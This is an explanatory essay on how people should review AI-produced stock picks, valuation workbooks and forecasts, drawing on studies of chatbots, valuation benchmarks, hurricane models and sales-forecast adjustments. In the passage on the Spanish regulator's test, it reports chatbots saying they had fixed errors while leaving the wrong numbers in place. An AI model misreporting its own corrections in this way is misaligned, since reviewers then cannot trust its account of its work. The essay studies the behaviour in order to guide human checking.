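Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk work at Spain's securities regulator, the Comisión Nacional del Mercado de Valores. From April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity each month which of the 35 companies in Spain's main share index would beat the index over the next month. Each chatbot gave every company a score from 0 to 1.

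They gave the chatbot three levels of guidance. The first was a simple question that left the method to the chatbot. The second was a set of detailed instructions that specified six categories, such as valuation, growth and financial health, with two measures in each and fixed weights. In the third, people reviewed the answers to the detailed instructions one at a time and had the chatbot correct bad arithmetic, old data and misread ratios.

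The chatbots wrote fluent explanations even when the numbers were wrong. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sorted the errors into four classes:

- **Finding data.** A chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German recruitment company, for Amadeus IT Group, the Spanish travel technology company. Others invented a closing price of 18.40 or divided a 2024 share price by 2025 earnings.
- **Understanding finance.** Chatbots treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although it can mean that a share is cheap. One read that a company was "overvalued" and turned the word into a ratio of 22. Another combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros.
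- **Calculating.** Besides the score of 0.71, a chatbot replaced missing earnings with zero and used the zero in its calculations. Another showed new workings but repeated its previous final score.
- **Checking and explaining its own work.** A chatbot admitted that a company's return on equity was wrong, stated the right figure and went on calculating with the wrong one. Another gave every bank the same score of 0.85.

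For a reviewer, the most important error to catch is a correction that leaves the mistake in place. A chatbot can say it has fixed an error without changing the final number, so someone has to recalculate the result after every correction.

The study gives no error rates, because they depend heavily on the wording of the question and the version of the chatbot. Arithmetic and data handling improved over the ten months, but all four classes of error still occurred in January 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors.

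To test whether guidance helped, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk built a portfolio from each set of scores, each month buying shares in the five highest-scoring companies and betting against the five lowest-scoring. The table shows each portfolio's average monthly return minus the index's. Directional accuracy is the share of all 35 companies for which a chatbot correctly predicted whether they would beat the index.

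| | Simple question | Detailed instructions | Instructions and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average excess return | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Average directional accuracy | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.571 |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that chatbots can beat the market but need substantial human oversight. Their evidence for detailed instructions is stronger than their evidence for review. Most of the gain in return, from 0.35 to 2.24%, came before anyone corrected an answer. Review added 0.80 points, mainly for ChatGPT and Perplexity, while average accuracy fell from 0.579 to 0.571. That drop is only about three predictions in 350 for each chatbot, but there is no sign that review improved the predictions overall. The return can rise even when accuracy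 falls because it depends on only ten of the 35 companies.

The test also lasted only ten months. The study's figures imply that each portfolio's excess return typically varied by 3 to 7 percentage points from month to month. An average over ten such months is uncertain by more than a point, so the extra 0.80 points could be luck. An excess return of 3.04% a month would compound to about 43% in a year, which is another reason to doubt it would last.

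The design can't isolate the reviewer's contribution either. The reviewed answers had both the detailed instructions and the human corrections, so comparing them with answers to the simple question mixes their effects. Comparing them with the unreviewed detailed answers is also flawed, because review gave the chatbot more attempts and more guidance. A fairer test would include a group in which the chatbot revised its answers without human help. Reviewers also sometimes finished after the first trading day of the month, the day the portfolios started. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen how prices had begun to move.

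The regulator also tested whether official company filings would help. Adding them raised the average excess return for the simple question from 0.4% to 1.0% but lowered it for the reviewed answers from 3.0% to 2.0%. Much of that drop came from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents to the end. A reliable source helps only if the model reads it, which a reviewer can test by asking about a figure near the end.

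### Dividing the checks between software and people

Software is better than people at checks that apply the same rule to thousands of cells. The professional workbooks behind GAUGE contain roughly 2,000 to 35,000 cells each. In seconds, a program can recalculate all of them, test every year's balance sheet, find every typed number among the formulas and compare past figures with the published accounts. It can also match a company's registration number, which would have caught the confusion between the two companies named Amadeus.

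The software needs the right rules, though. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) compared people with two general-purpose inspection programs on spreadsheets containing 97 naturally occurring errors. People found 54 of the errors, or 56%. The programs flagged only five errors in 970 chances. Those programs are old and were not written to test accounting rules, but the result is a warning against relying on a generic error scan. Even the best manual method, in which a team inspects every cell, has a success rate of only 80%, according to *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010).

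A person still has to read the workbook to find errors that break no rule. Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause of failure in every workbook in their test that gave a wrong answer. In 44% of cases the agent had misread the instructions, and in 28% it had lacked professional judgment. Mistakes in building the workbook, such as leaving out the last of 46 loan payments, accounted for 11%, and missing or broken output for 15%. In the remaining 2%, the agent had failed to catch an implausible result, such as a product used by more than 100% of customers.

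Hard checks miss an even larger share of the errors that better agents make. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, compared with 52% among the other eight. So as agents improve, passing every hard check becomes weaker evidence that a valuation is right.

One agent, for instance, built a forecast that paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. The balance sheet can still balance after such a mistake, because the extra pay reduces cash and equity by the same amount. The cash flows can also match, and every formula can be live. But a reader who knows that the company pays its 200 employees about $12 million a year will question a forecast of $24 million.

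## Judging the assumptions in a valuation

A valuation workbook can pass every mechanical check and still produce a bad share price if an assumption is bad. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether each important assumption suits the company, and how much a different assumption would change the value.

### How much one assumption can change the value

Suppose a company generates 10 million dollars this year, and its cash flow will grow by 2% a year for ever. Next year's cash flow is 10.2 million. At a discount rate of 9%, the business is worth

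10.2/(0.09 − 0.02) = 145.7 million

and at 7.53% it is worth

10.2/(0.0753 − 0.02) = 184.4 million

The second value is about 27% higher. The two rates differ by 1.47 percentage points, the median difference Lu and colleagues found between two analysts' rates for the same company.

The effect depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Here the lower rate narrows the gap from 7 points to 5.53. If the company were growing at 4%, the same change would narrow the gap from 5 points to 3.53 and raise the value by 42%. Debt increases the effect on the shares. If the company in the first example owes 60 million, its shares are worth 85.7 million at the higher rate and 124.4 million at the lower one, a difference of 45%. Krumdick and colleagues point out that an error of one percentage point can change a large company's valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

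Analysts can arrive at such different rates without making a mistake. For a company with no debt, the discount rate is the cost of equity, which analysts commonly calculate as

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

The risk-free rate is the return on safe government bonds. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and the equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares. With a risk-free rate of 4%, a beta of 1 and a premium of 5%, the cost of equity is 9%. Two analysts of the same company typically differ by 0.32 in their estimates of beta. Lowering beta by that amount, to 0.68, reduces the cost of equity to 7.4%, so a typical disagreement about beta alone can produce the difference in the example.

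### How far analysts disagree

Lu and colleagues measured this disagreement with 1,001 workbooks that practising analysts had built for commercial work. For 65 of the companies, two or three analysts had each built a workbook independently. The team graded one analyst's workbook using another's as the answer key, then swapped them. They compared up to nine quantities and counted two figures as agreeing if they differed by no more than 5% for revenue, half a percentage point for the discount rate and 10% for the share price.

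The median score was 0.33, so two analysts typically agreed on only a third of the quantities. Of the 108 comparisons, 92.6% scored below 0.70. A third still scored below 0.70 when the team made every tolerance four times as wide.

| Quantity | Comparisons in which the analysts agreed | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 0.36 points |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | Not reported |
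| Equity risk premium | 42% | 1.14 points |
| Tax rate | 32% | 3.85 points |
| Beta | 27% | 0.32 |
| Growth rate after the forecast | 27% | 1.00 point |
| Share price | 24% | 25% |
| Discount rate | 13% | 1.47 points |

Analysts agreed most often on the risk-free rate, which anyone can look up, and least often on the discount rate, which combines several judgments. The exact order depends partly on how close two values had to be to count as agreement, and half a percentage point is a strict limit for a discount rate. In the tenth of cases with the largest differences, discount rates differed by at least 3.74 percentage points and share prices by at least 107%, although the price figure is based on only 17 pairs of workbooks.

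Some of the disagreement could have arisen because the analysts worked at different dates or for different purposes. To reduce the effect of dates, the team looked separately at workbooks built from the same year's accounts. The median score was still 0.33, and the analysts did not agree within 10% in any of the 14 price comparisons. The study can't show which analyst was closer to the true value. But a reviewer who rejects an agent's discount rate only because it differs from their own would often have to reject another professional's rate too.

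### Ranges in place of a single right answer

Lu and colleagues used these workbooks to set the range of discount rates that GAUGE accepts. An accepted rate must be within 3.74 points of the rate in an analyst's workbook for the same company. It must also fall within the industry range, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the rates that analysts used. If the analyst used 9% and the industry range is 7 to 11%, the first condition allows 5.26 to 12.74%, so the accepted range is 7 to 11%. A rate that misses the accepted range by no more than half the range's width, here 2 points, earns partial credit.

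The benchmark treats price-to-earnings ratios in a similar way, with a margin of 20%. But it scores profit margins by how close they are to one analyst's forecast, so that part of the benchmark still relies on a single right answer, which the study criticises.

The team tested the industry ranges on discount rates from companies they had not used to calculate the ranges. Of these rates, 82% fell within the ranges. The team then moved each rate up and down by 1.47 points, and only 29% of the altered rates fell outside the ranges. That share rose to 58% for rates moved by 2.94 points and 80% for those moved by 4.41 points.

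A range can therefore catch a very unusual discount rate but will miss many costly errors. In the example above, moving the rate from 9% to 6.06% raises the value from 145.7 million to about 251 million. A change of that size would pass this test about four times in ten.

### How analysts, students and AI agents scored

Software checks 29 of GAUGE's 56 criteria, a language model grades 23 against written standards, and the other four use numerical rules such as the range for the discount rate. Each criterion scores 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. The final score is an average of these, capped for workbooks with a serious structural failure.

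Lu and colleagues gave three tasks each to 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students. They ran 24 AI agents on 48 tasks each between 16 and 23 July 2026. The table shows the three groups of people and some of the agents. Its last two columns give the share of criteria that finished workbooks passed.

| Group or agent | Score | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgment criteria passed |
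|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6 | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.5 | 86% | 73% |
| Kimi k2.7-code | 41.3 | 86% | 59% |
| GLM 5.2 | 41.0 | 80% | 58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.7 | 85% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.3 | 61% | 21% |

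Across the 24 agents, the median gap between the mechanical and judgment pass rates was 26 percentage points. The senior analysts' gap was 3.6 points, so harder judgment criteria alone don't explain the agents' gap. Claude Fable 5 built workbooks about as soundly as the senior analysts but passed fewer of the judgment criteria. It scored 73.3 for communication and traceable sources and 34.9 for forecasting, so a clear, well-sourced memo is weak evidence that the forecast behind it is good.

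The overall scores are harder to interpret than the pass rates. Claude Fable 5 passed more criteria of both kinds than the junior analysts did, yet its overall score was lower, perhaps because people reached the "excellent" level more often. But under the study's published rules, software checks can earn at most 60 points, and they make up 54% of the graded results. If every result counted equally, even a perfect workbook would score about 78, well below the senior analysts' average of 88.3. The actual weighting is more complicated, and one of the study's examples is a software check that can earn more than a pass, so the published rules may be incomplete. The order of the three human groups is more reliable than the exact gap between them and the agents.

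The conditions also favoured people. They had no time limit and typically took three to five hours per task, while each agent had 30 minutes per attempt. Where providers allowed it, the team turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi k2.7-code, which could not run without extended reasoning, came first and fourth. Developers have released stronger models since July 2026, so the best agents would probably score higher now.

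The grading model, Claude Opus 4.8, comes from the same company as the two leading agents, so it may favor them. When the team regraded 96 workbooks with GPT-5.6-sol, all eight agents in the sample got lower grades, but Claude Fable 5 still came first. A bias in favor of the human analysts is harder to rule out. The workbooks used to set the ranges came from the same commercial network as the analysts who took the test, so the analysts may have scored well partly because they share its habits.

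In one training experiment, giving an agent a table of typical industry assumptions raised its valuation judgment score by 4.0 points. In another, training a model on 146 successful examples raised its valuation score by 8.4 points but lowered its assumptions score by 4.9, and the overall score did not clearly change. These results suggest that an agent can learn which numbers are usual without getting better at fitting them to a particular company. As agents improve in this way, fewer of their assumptions will probably look odd, and reviewers will have to rely more on the reasons for them.

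### Assumptions a reviewer should question

The agents' weaknesses in GAUGE show where a reviewer should look first:

- A round discount rate may be a guess. Of the agents' rates, 40% were multiples of half a point, compared with 12% in professional workbooks. The rounding itself does little harm, since a quarter of a point changes the value in the first example by less than 4%. But a rate of exactly 9% may mean that the agent never worked it out from the company's debt, beta and borrowing costs, so the reviewer should ask for the calculation. The agents did rank companies by risk about as consistently with the analysts as the analysts did with one another.
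- Spending on upkeep needs to be separate from spending on growth. Only 2% of the workbooks to which this criterion applied made the distinction. Suppose the company in the first example takes in 28 million before investment and spends 18 million, of which 12 million replaces worn-out equipment and 6 million opens new sites. If it needs only half of the new sites to grow by 2% a year, it can spend 15 million instead, and its value rises from 145.7 to 189 million. A workbook that cuts spending to 10 million would give 262 million, but the company couldn't replace its equipment.
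- Costs do not all fall when sales fall. Agents rarely separated fixed costs, such as rent, from costs that vary with sales. If a company has sales of 100 million, fixed costs of 60 million and variable costs of 30 million, a 10% fall in sales cuts its profit from 10 to 3 million. A forecast that treats all the costs as variable would show a profit of 9 million.
- A sensitivity test should vary the business as well as the formula. Only 9% of the applicable workbooks tested operating drivers, such as prices and sales volumes. Most of the others tested only financial inputs or had no adequate test.

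One of the better workbooks shows the last weakness. Claude Fable 5 valued the US industrial company Emerson at $99.13 a share, when the market price was $135.20. The balance sheet balanced, the formulas worked and the agent explained how it had calculated its discount rate of 8.85%. About 74% of the business's value came from the years after the forecast period.

The agent tested discount rates from 7.85 to 9.85% and long-term growth from 1.5 to 3.5%. Its table showed how the value depends on those two numbers, but not what would happen if Emerson sold less equipment or had to cut its prices. The grading model gave the test a failing grade in all five of its votes. Lu and colleagues note that the agent had copied the two inputs from an example in its instructions, so clearer instructions might have produced a better test. For an industrial company, the instructions could specify sales volume,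 prices and the profit on extra sales. For a bank, they could specify loan growth and the margin between interest earned and interest paid.

Balisagar (2026), in *On the Future of the Valuation and Damages Expert*, warns that an expert who sees a confident AI draft first may find it hard to set aside. A reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down a range for each of the discount rate, growth and profit margin before opening the workbook. If the agent's figure falls outside its range, the reviewer can look for a fact about the company that explains the difference. For example, if a large contract ends next year, the lost sales belong in the cash flow forecast. Raising the discount rate as well would count the loss twice.

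### The case for a statistical model

If professionals disagree this much, their judgment may be a poor standard for correcting a machine. *Validating Valuation* (Baker, Gelbach and Talley, 2026) makes this argument about court cases, in which each side pays its own expert. It argues that conventional methods leave so many choices open that an expert can reach a value that suits the client without breaking any rule. In a dispute over the computer company Dell, the two sides' valuations differed by about $28 billion, or 126%.

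Baker and colleagues tested how far an expert could move a multiples-based valuation. They took 10,000 random cases, each a US listed company on a particular date between 2000 and 2020, and valued each one in 24 ways by varying four ordinary choices: which of two textbooks' lists of features to use for choosing similar companies, whether to use five, seven or nine companies, which of two measures of similarity to use, and whether to take the mean or the median multiple. They compared the results with the company's actual market value.

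For the trucking company Landstar, the estimates ran from $3.8 billion to $9.7 billion, when the market valued it at about $4.5 billion. To imitate a dispute, the team assumed that one side's expert would choose the second-lowest of the 24 estimates and the other side's the second-highest. Across the 10,000 cases, the low choices clustered around 25% below the market value and the high choices around 25% above it, so the two experts would often differ by about half the company's market value.

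Taking the median of the 24 estimates removed most of this bias but left large errors. About 10% of the medians were more than 40% too low, and 13% were more than 40% too high.

The alternative is to let past data decide how much weight each similar company gets. In its simplest form, the model predicts a company's value as

value = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the market values of k other companies in the industry, b₁ to bₖ are their weights and b₀ is a constant. One version, called the lasso, chooses the weights that minimise

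Σ(actual value − predicted value)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

The first part is the squared error over past dates. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty reduces the weights of uninformative companies to zero, so the expert no longer chooses the peers.

These models were roughly unbiased, and their errors varied less than those of the conventional method. Predicting market value directly worked better than predicting a multiple first, and daily data worked better than quarterly data. The best version predicted the company's daily share returns and applied them to its last known market value:

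value on the date = value at the end of the quarter × (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + rₙ)

The r terms are the predicted returns for each of the n trading days since the end of the quarter, where n is at most 50. If a company was worth $1 billion at the end of March and the predicted returns add up to a 3% rise, the estimate is $1.03 billion.

Most of that answer comes from the company's own recent market value, which the conventional method does not use, so the comparison favours the new method. Last quarter's market value, left unchanged, would be a fairer baseline. Machine learning also contributed less than the argument implies. Ordinary regression with a simple average of the industry's returns did about as well as the lasso, and Baker and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the daily returns.

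The approach is still useful in some disputes. When a takeover offer has changed a company's share price, a model can start from the price before the offer and estimate how it would have moved without the offer. Baker and colleagues tried this on DFC Global, a payday lender that a private equity firm bought in 2014. Some shareholders sued, arguing that the buyout price was too low.

| Source of the estimate | Dollars per share |
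|---|---|
| Shareholders' expert | 17.90 |
| Company's expert | 7.94 |
| Price paid in the takeover | 9.50 |
| Court's first decision | 10.21 |
| Models using quarterly market values | 13.59 to 15.08 |
| Models using daily market values | 6.98 to 9.74 |
| Models using daily returns | 8.04 to 9.19 |

The models' estimates run from $6.98 to $15.08, so an expert could still change the value substantially by choosing the data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a judge ask each expert to report how large the model's errors were on data it had not learned from, then give more weight to the model with smaller errors. They prefer daily returns by that standard. Their evidence for that choice is weaker for DFC than for most companies, because DFC was a lender and they had left financial companies out of the 10,000 cases.

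The case also shows how changing an assumption can hide the effect of correcting an error. The company pointed out an error in the court's DCF. The judge corrected it but also changed the long-term growth rate, and the final value rose only from $10.21 to $10.30. Delaware's Supreme Court found that the evidence did not support the new growth rate and sent the case back, and the two sides then settled. A reviewer who sees two changes cancel out should ask for a separate reason for each.

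Other research supports the use of machine learning where share prices are available. In *Relative Valuation with Machine Learning*, Geertsema and Lu (2023) trained models to predict multiples and choose similar companies. On data outside the training set, the models were substantially more accurate than traditional methods, and the advantage held over time and across types of company. Share prices also tended to move towards the models' valuations over the following month. This is stronger evidence than a match with current prices, because it suggests that the valuations captured something that market prices did not yet reflect.

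Machine learning may also help with the discount rate. *Machine Learning Earnings Forecasting and Implied Cost of Capital* (Chattopadhyay, Fang and Mohanram, 2022) uses it to forecast earnings. For smaller companies and those with volatile earnings, the forecast errors were 6 to 10% lower than with existing methods. An analyst can use such forecasts to calculate the implied cost of capital, which is the discount rate that would justify the current share price. In the first example, a market value of 145.7 million, cash flow of 10.2 million next year and growth of 2% imply a rate of 10.2/145.7 + 0.02, or 9%. Rates based on the machine-learned forecasts matched later share returns better than rates from existing models.

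### Private and unusual companies

An analyst can't directly apply the returns method or the implied cost of capital to a private company, because it has no daily share price. The analyst can still train a model on listed companies and apply it to the private company's accounts. But listed shares are easy to sell, which can raise their price, and that price usually excludes the extra amount a buyer would pay for control of the business. The analyst has to adjust for both differences.

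Finding similar companies is also harder because a private company can fit several industry labels, descriptions of it are often incomplete, and the right comparison depends on the purpose of the valuation (*What Makes a Peer?*, 2026). A business that delivers boxes of ingredients could count as a food retailer, a delivery company or a subscription service, and each group may trade at a different multiple. *What Makes a Peer?* also explains that some models express a predicted multiple as a weighted average of other companies' multiples. A reviewer can then see which companies the model relied on and reject a poor match.

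A company's accounts can be misleading in ways that a person who knows the business would notice but a model might not. Suppose the owner of a small company takes a salary of $50,000 for work that a hired manager would do for $200,000. A new owner would have to pay the full salary, so the reported earnings are $150,000 too high. A model that values the company at eight times reported earnings would overvalue it by $1.2 million, even if it made no error with the data it received.

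The test by Baker and colleagues offers little evidence about such companies. A company was included only if it had eight consecutive quarters of data and at least nine others in its industry had complete data. These rules excluded companies with few peers or a short history, which are often the hardest to value. The models also assume that a company's relationship to its peers will stay the same, and the team warns that this assumption may fail when a company is close to bankruptcy.

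Low variation is a weaker advantage when nobody can observe the value. A rule that priced every private company at eight times earnings would give every user the same answer, however poorly it suited the company. Balisagar is similarly concerned that experts who use similar AI tools may share the tools' blind spots and appear to agree for that reason. He also argues that an honest disagreement between experts is useful to a court, because it shows the range of possible values.

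When a listed company has many peers, a reviewer can reasonably ask for an explanation whenever a DCF valuation is far from a well-tested model's estimate. The same gap may arise for a private company with few peers because the model lacks information. The reviewer then learns more by checking the owner's salary, the main contracts and the upkeep costs, and can report the value as a range if those facts don't settle the discount rate or growth rate.

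## Deciding when to overrule the model

A reviewer who doubts a plausible output still has to decide whether to change it. Suppose an AI model forecasts 20 mm of rain and the forecaster expects 40 mm, or a workbook uses 3% long-term growth and the reviewer thinks 1% is right. The reviewer may know something the model could not use, or may be less accurate than the model, and studies of past changes have found many examples of both.

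### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then overrule the equation, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

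A forecaster may see on radar that a storm has stalled since the model run began, and someone reviewing a business valuation may learn that the company's largest customer is leaving. A model can't use a fact it never received, and it can't learn the effect of a rare event from data with almost no examples. Forecasters also know the local geography and each model's strengths and weaknesses, as Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* (2024) explains. Rare events often do the most damage, so an expert who is right only about those events may still be worth having.

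The case against overrides is just as old. Meehl also reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. People weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and they see patterns in random variation. They can also count evidence twice. A forecaster who raises a rainfall forecast because the air is humid may be counting the humidity twice, since the model already used it. This is hard to check with a neural network, because nobody can easily trace how much the humidity contributed to its forecast.

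Both sides accept that a real broken leg justifies an override. They disagree about how often experts recognise one correctly, which can be measured wherever someone has kept the original forecast, the revised forecast and the outcome.

### Forecasters' changes to rainfall guidance

The longest record comes from the Weather Prediction Center, which produces national rainfall forecasts for the United States. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared two decades of its forecasts with the physics-based models that the forecasters used. They measured accuracy with the threat score:

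threat score = hits/(hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a place where the forecast predicted at least 1 inch (25.4 mm) of rain in a day and that much fell. For the first day ahead, the forecasters scored 20 to 40% better than two US models. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5 to 15% better than ECMWF's single forecast. The US global model's score was rising too, from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but at that rate it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' level.

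Part of this lead came from timing. The forecasters issued their overnight forecast five hours after the US global model's results arrived and three hours after ECMWF's, so they could look at newer observations.

A fairer comparison is with an automatic system that blended several models and corrected their usual errors. Its forecast was ready an hour before the forecasters' deadline, and in 2012 its scores for both 1 inch and 3 inches of rain were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, although we might expect an expert to help most at 3 inches. Much of what the forecasters added to the raw models was therefore probably blending and bias correction, which software can also do.

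Novak and colleagues sorted forecasters' changes to temperature forecasts by how far they moved away from a statistically corrected US model. Frequent small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Rare changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more usually went in the right direction and reduced it by about 15%. But the average of ECMWF's ensemble, once corrected for bias, was better guidance than the US model, and it was more accurate than the forecasters when predicting five to seven days ahead.

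The center responded by telling forecasters to start from the most accurate guidance and to change it only when they were confident. One useful change was to remove from the blend a model that had produced a nonexistent tropical cyclone. A forecaster can defend that decision to a colleague much more easily than a general feeling that the blend is too dry.

### Forecasters and an AI model in two hurricane seasons

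All of those forecasts predate AI weather models. The clearest recent comparison is for hurricanes, because the US National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its official forecasts beside those of the models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the center used AI models in its daily work. The table compares the average errors of the official forecast and Google DeepMind's hurricane ensemble, always for the same set of forecasts.

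| Average error, official forecast / DeepMind | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, nautical miles | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, nautical miles | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, knots | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, knots | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

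Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's short-range lead in the Atlantic slight, but its track error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the forecasters'. The forecasters predicted wind speed as accurately as DeepMind in the Atlantic and clearly better in the Pacific. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific.

The forecasters could often see DeepMind's forecast along with many others, so the official track was a human blend that moved away from what turned out to be the best single source. They could not have known in June 2025 that it would be the best. That excuse is weaker for 2026, when DeepMind led again. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track error at five days was as much as 30% smaller than the official one.

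Some of the difference is deliberate. Models can shift a storm's track back and forth every six or twelve hours, and a county can't order, cancel and reorder an evacuation at that pace. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast had a much smaller average track error than the official one, but its track jumped around more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A reviewer may have good reason to change a forecast to keep it steady, but the change will count as a mistake in an accuracy score.

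Forecasters have also done well on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The official wind forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time for Atlantic storms from 2023 to 2025 that rapidly intensified or were forecast to. That three-year comparison probably leaves out DeepMind's model, which the center first used in 2025, so forecasters may not have the same advantage over it.

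Rapid intensification is a closer parallel to extreme rain than a storm's track is, because many AI models tend to predict peaks that are too low. ECMWF's AI model underpredicted hurricane winds so badly that its wind forecasts were worse than simple climatology. Local 10 reports that ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that reduced the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. When an error repeats like this, correcting it in software is better than asking each forecaster to add a few knots by hand.

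The Met Office expects its forecasters to keep a central role. Its *AI in weather science* says that meteorologists will continue to validate and issue forecasts and warnings, and that senior forecasters advise on how to refine model output. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes research on using machine learning to identify likely hazards, so that forecasters can concentrate on those instead of producing routine forecasts. These descriptions come without accuracy figures, but the plan fits the American evidence because it would move forecasters away from frequent small changes and towards the few cases that might need a large one.

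### Managers' changes to sales forecasts

Businesses have a similar record for sales. Companies that make or sell many products use software to forecast demand for each one, and managers then change some of the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

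*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail, although its figures may differ from the final ones. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and changed far fewer. The table covers about 12,900 changed forecasts. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and a change counts as large if it was above the median for its group.

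| Change | Mean error before and after | Median error before and after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1 → 39.6% | 20.2 → 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9 → 26.6% | 20.7 → 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1 → 64.9% | 21.2 → 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9 → 28.5% | 25.0 → 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

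When the manufacturers raised a forecast by a small amount, they got the direction right only 55% of the time. The retailer's small increases were wrong more often than right. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism, for example about how much a promotion will sell.

The mean and median errors for the manufacturers' increases support opposite conclusions, partly because a forecast that is too high can have a much larger percentage error than one that is too low. If a company forecasts 200 units and sells 50, the error is 300%, but if it forecasts 50 and sells 200, the error is only 75%. Forecasts that are far too high therefore dominate the mean. The median suggests that the typical increase helped a little, while a minority made the forecast much worse.

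The retailer's managers were also correcting forecasts from weak software. A forecast that repeated last week's sales had a smaller mean error than both the software's forecasts and the managers' adjusted forecasts. A better model would have left the managers with less to correct, and their successful reductions might have been smaller.

The size of a change probably mattered because it reflected the information behind it, so it does not follow that reviewers should make their changes large. A manager who knows that a supermarket has cancelled an order makes a large change, while one with only a hunch makes a small one. Fildes and colleagues use size as a sign of how reliable the manager thought the information was.

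A reviewer with a strong reason to adjust a forecast can still keep the change small, because a smaller change in the right direction is less likely to overshoot. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 110. An increase of less than 20 units reduces the error, and a larger one adds to it. Among the manufacturers' increases, 34% went in the wrong direction, 32% went in the right direction but passed the actual figure, and 34% stopped short of it. Those that stopped short always reduced the error.

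Sales forecasts feed into a discounted cash flow valuation, so a reviewer who raises a company's expected growth is making much the same kind of change as the managers who adjusted sales forecasts. Those managers learned within weeks whether they had been right, but they still made the same mistake repeatedly. After a change in the wrong direction, a third of the manufacturers' next changes were wrong as well. A reviewer who alters a discount rate gets no such feedback. In the Spanish regulator's test of chatbots, human correction did not raise the share of right predictions, so there is little reason to expect valuation reviewers to do better.

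### Experiments on people working with AI

Experiments can separate a person's contribution from the machine's by testing each alone and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

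People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer does.

When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, letting people decide gave worse results than leaving the decision to the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people classifying birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

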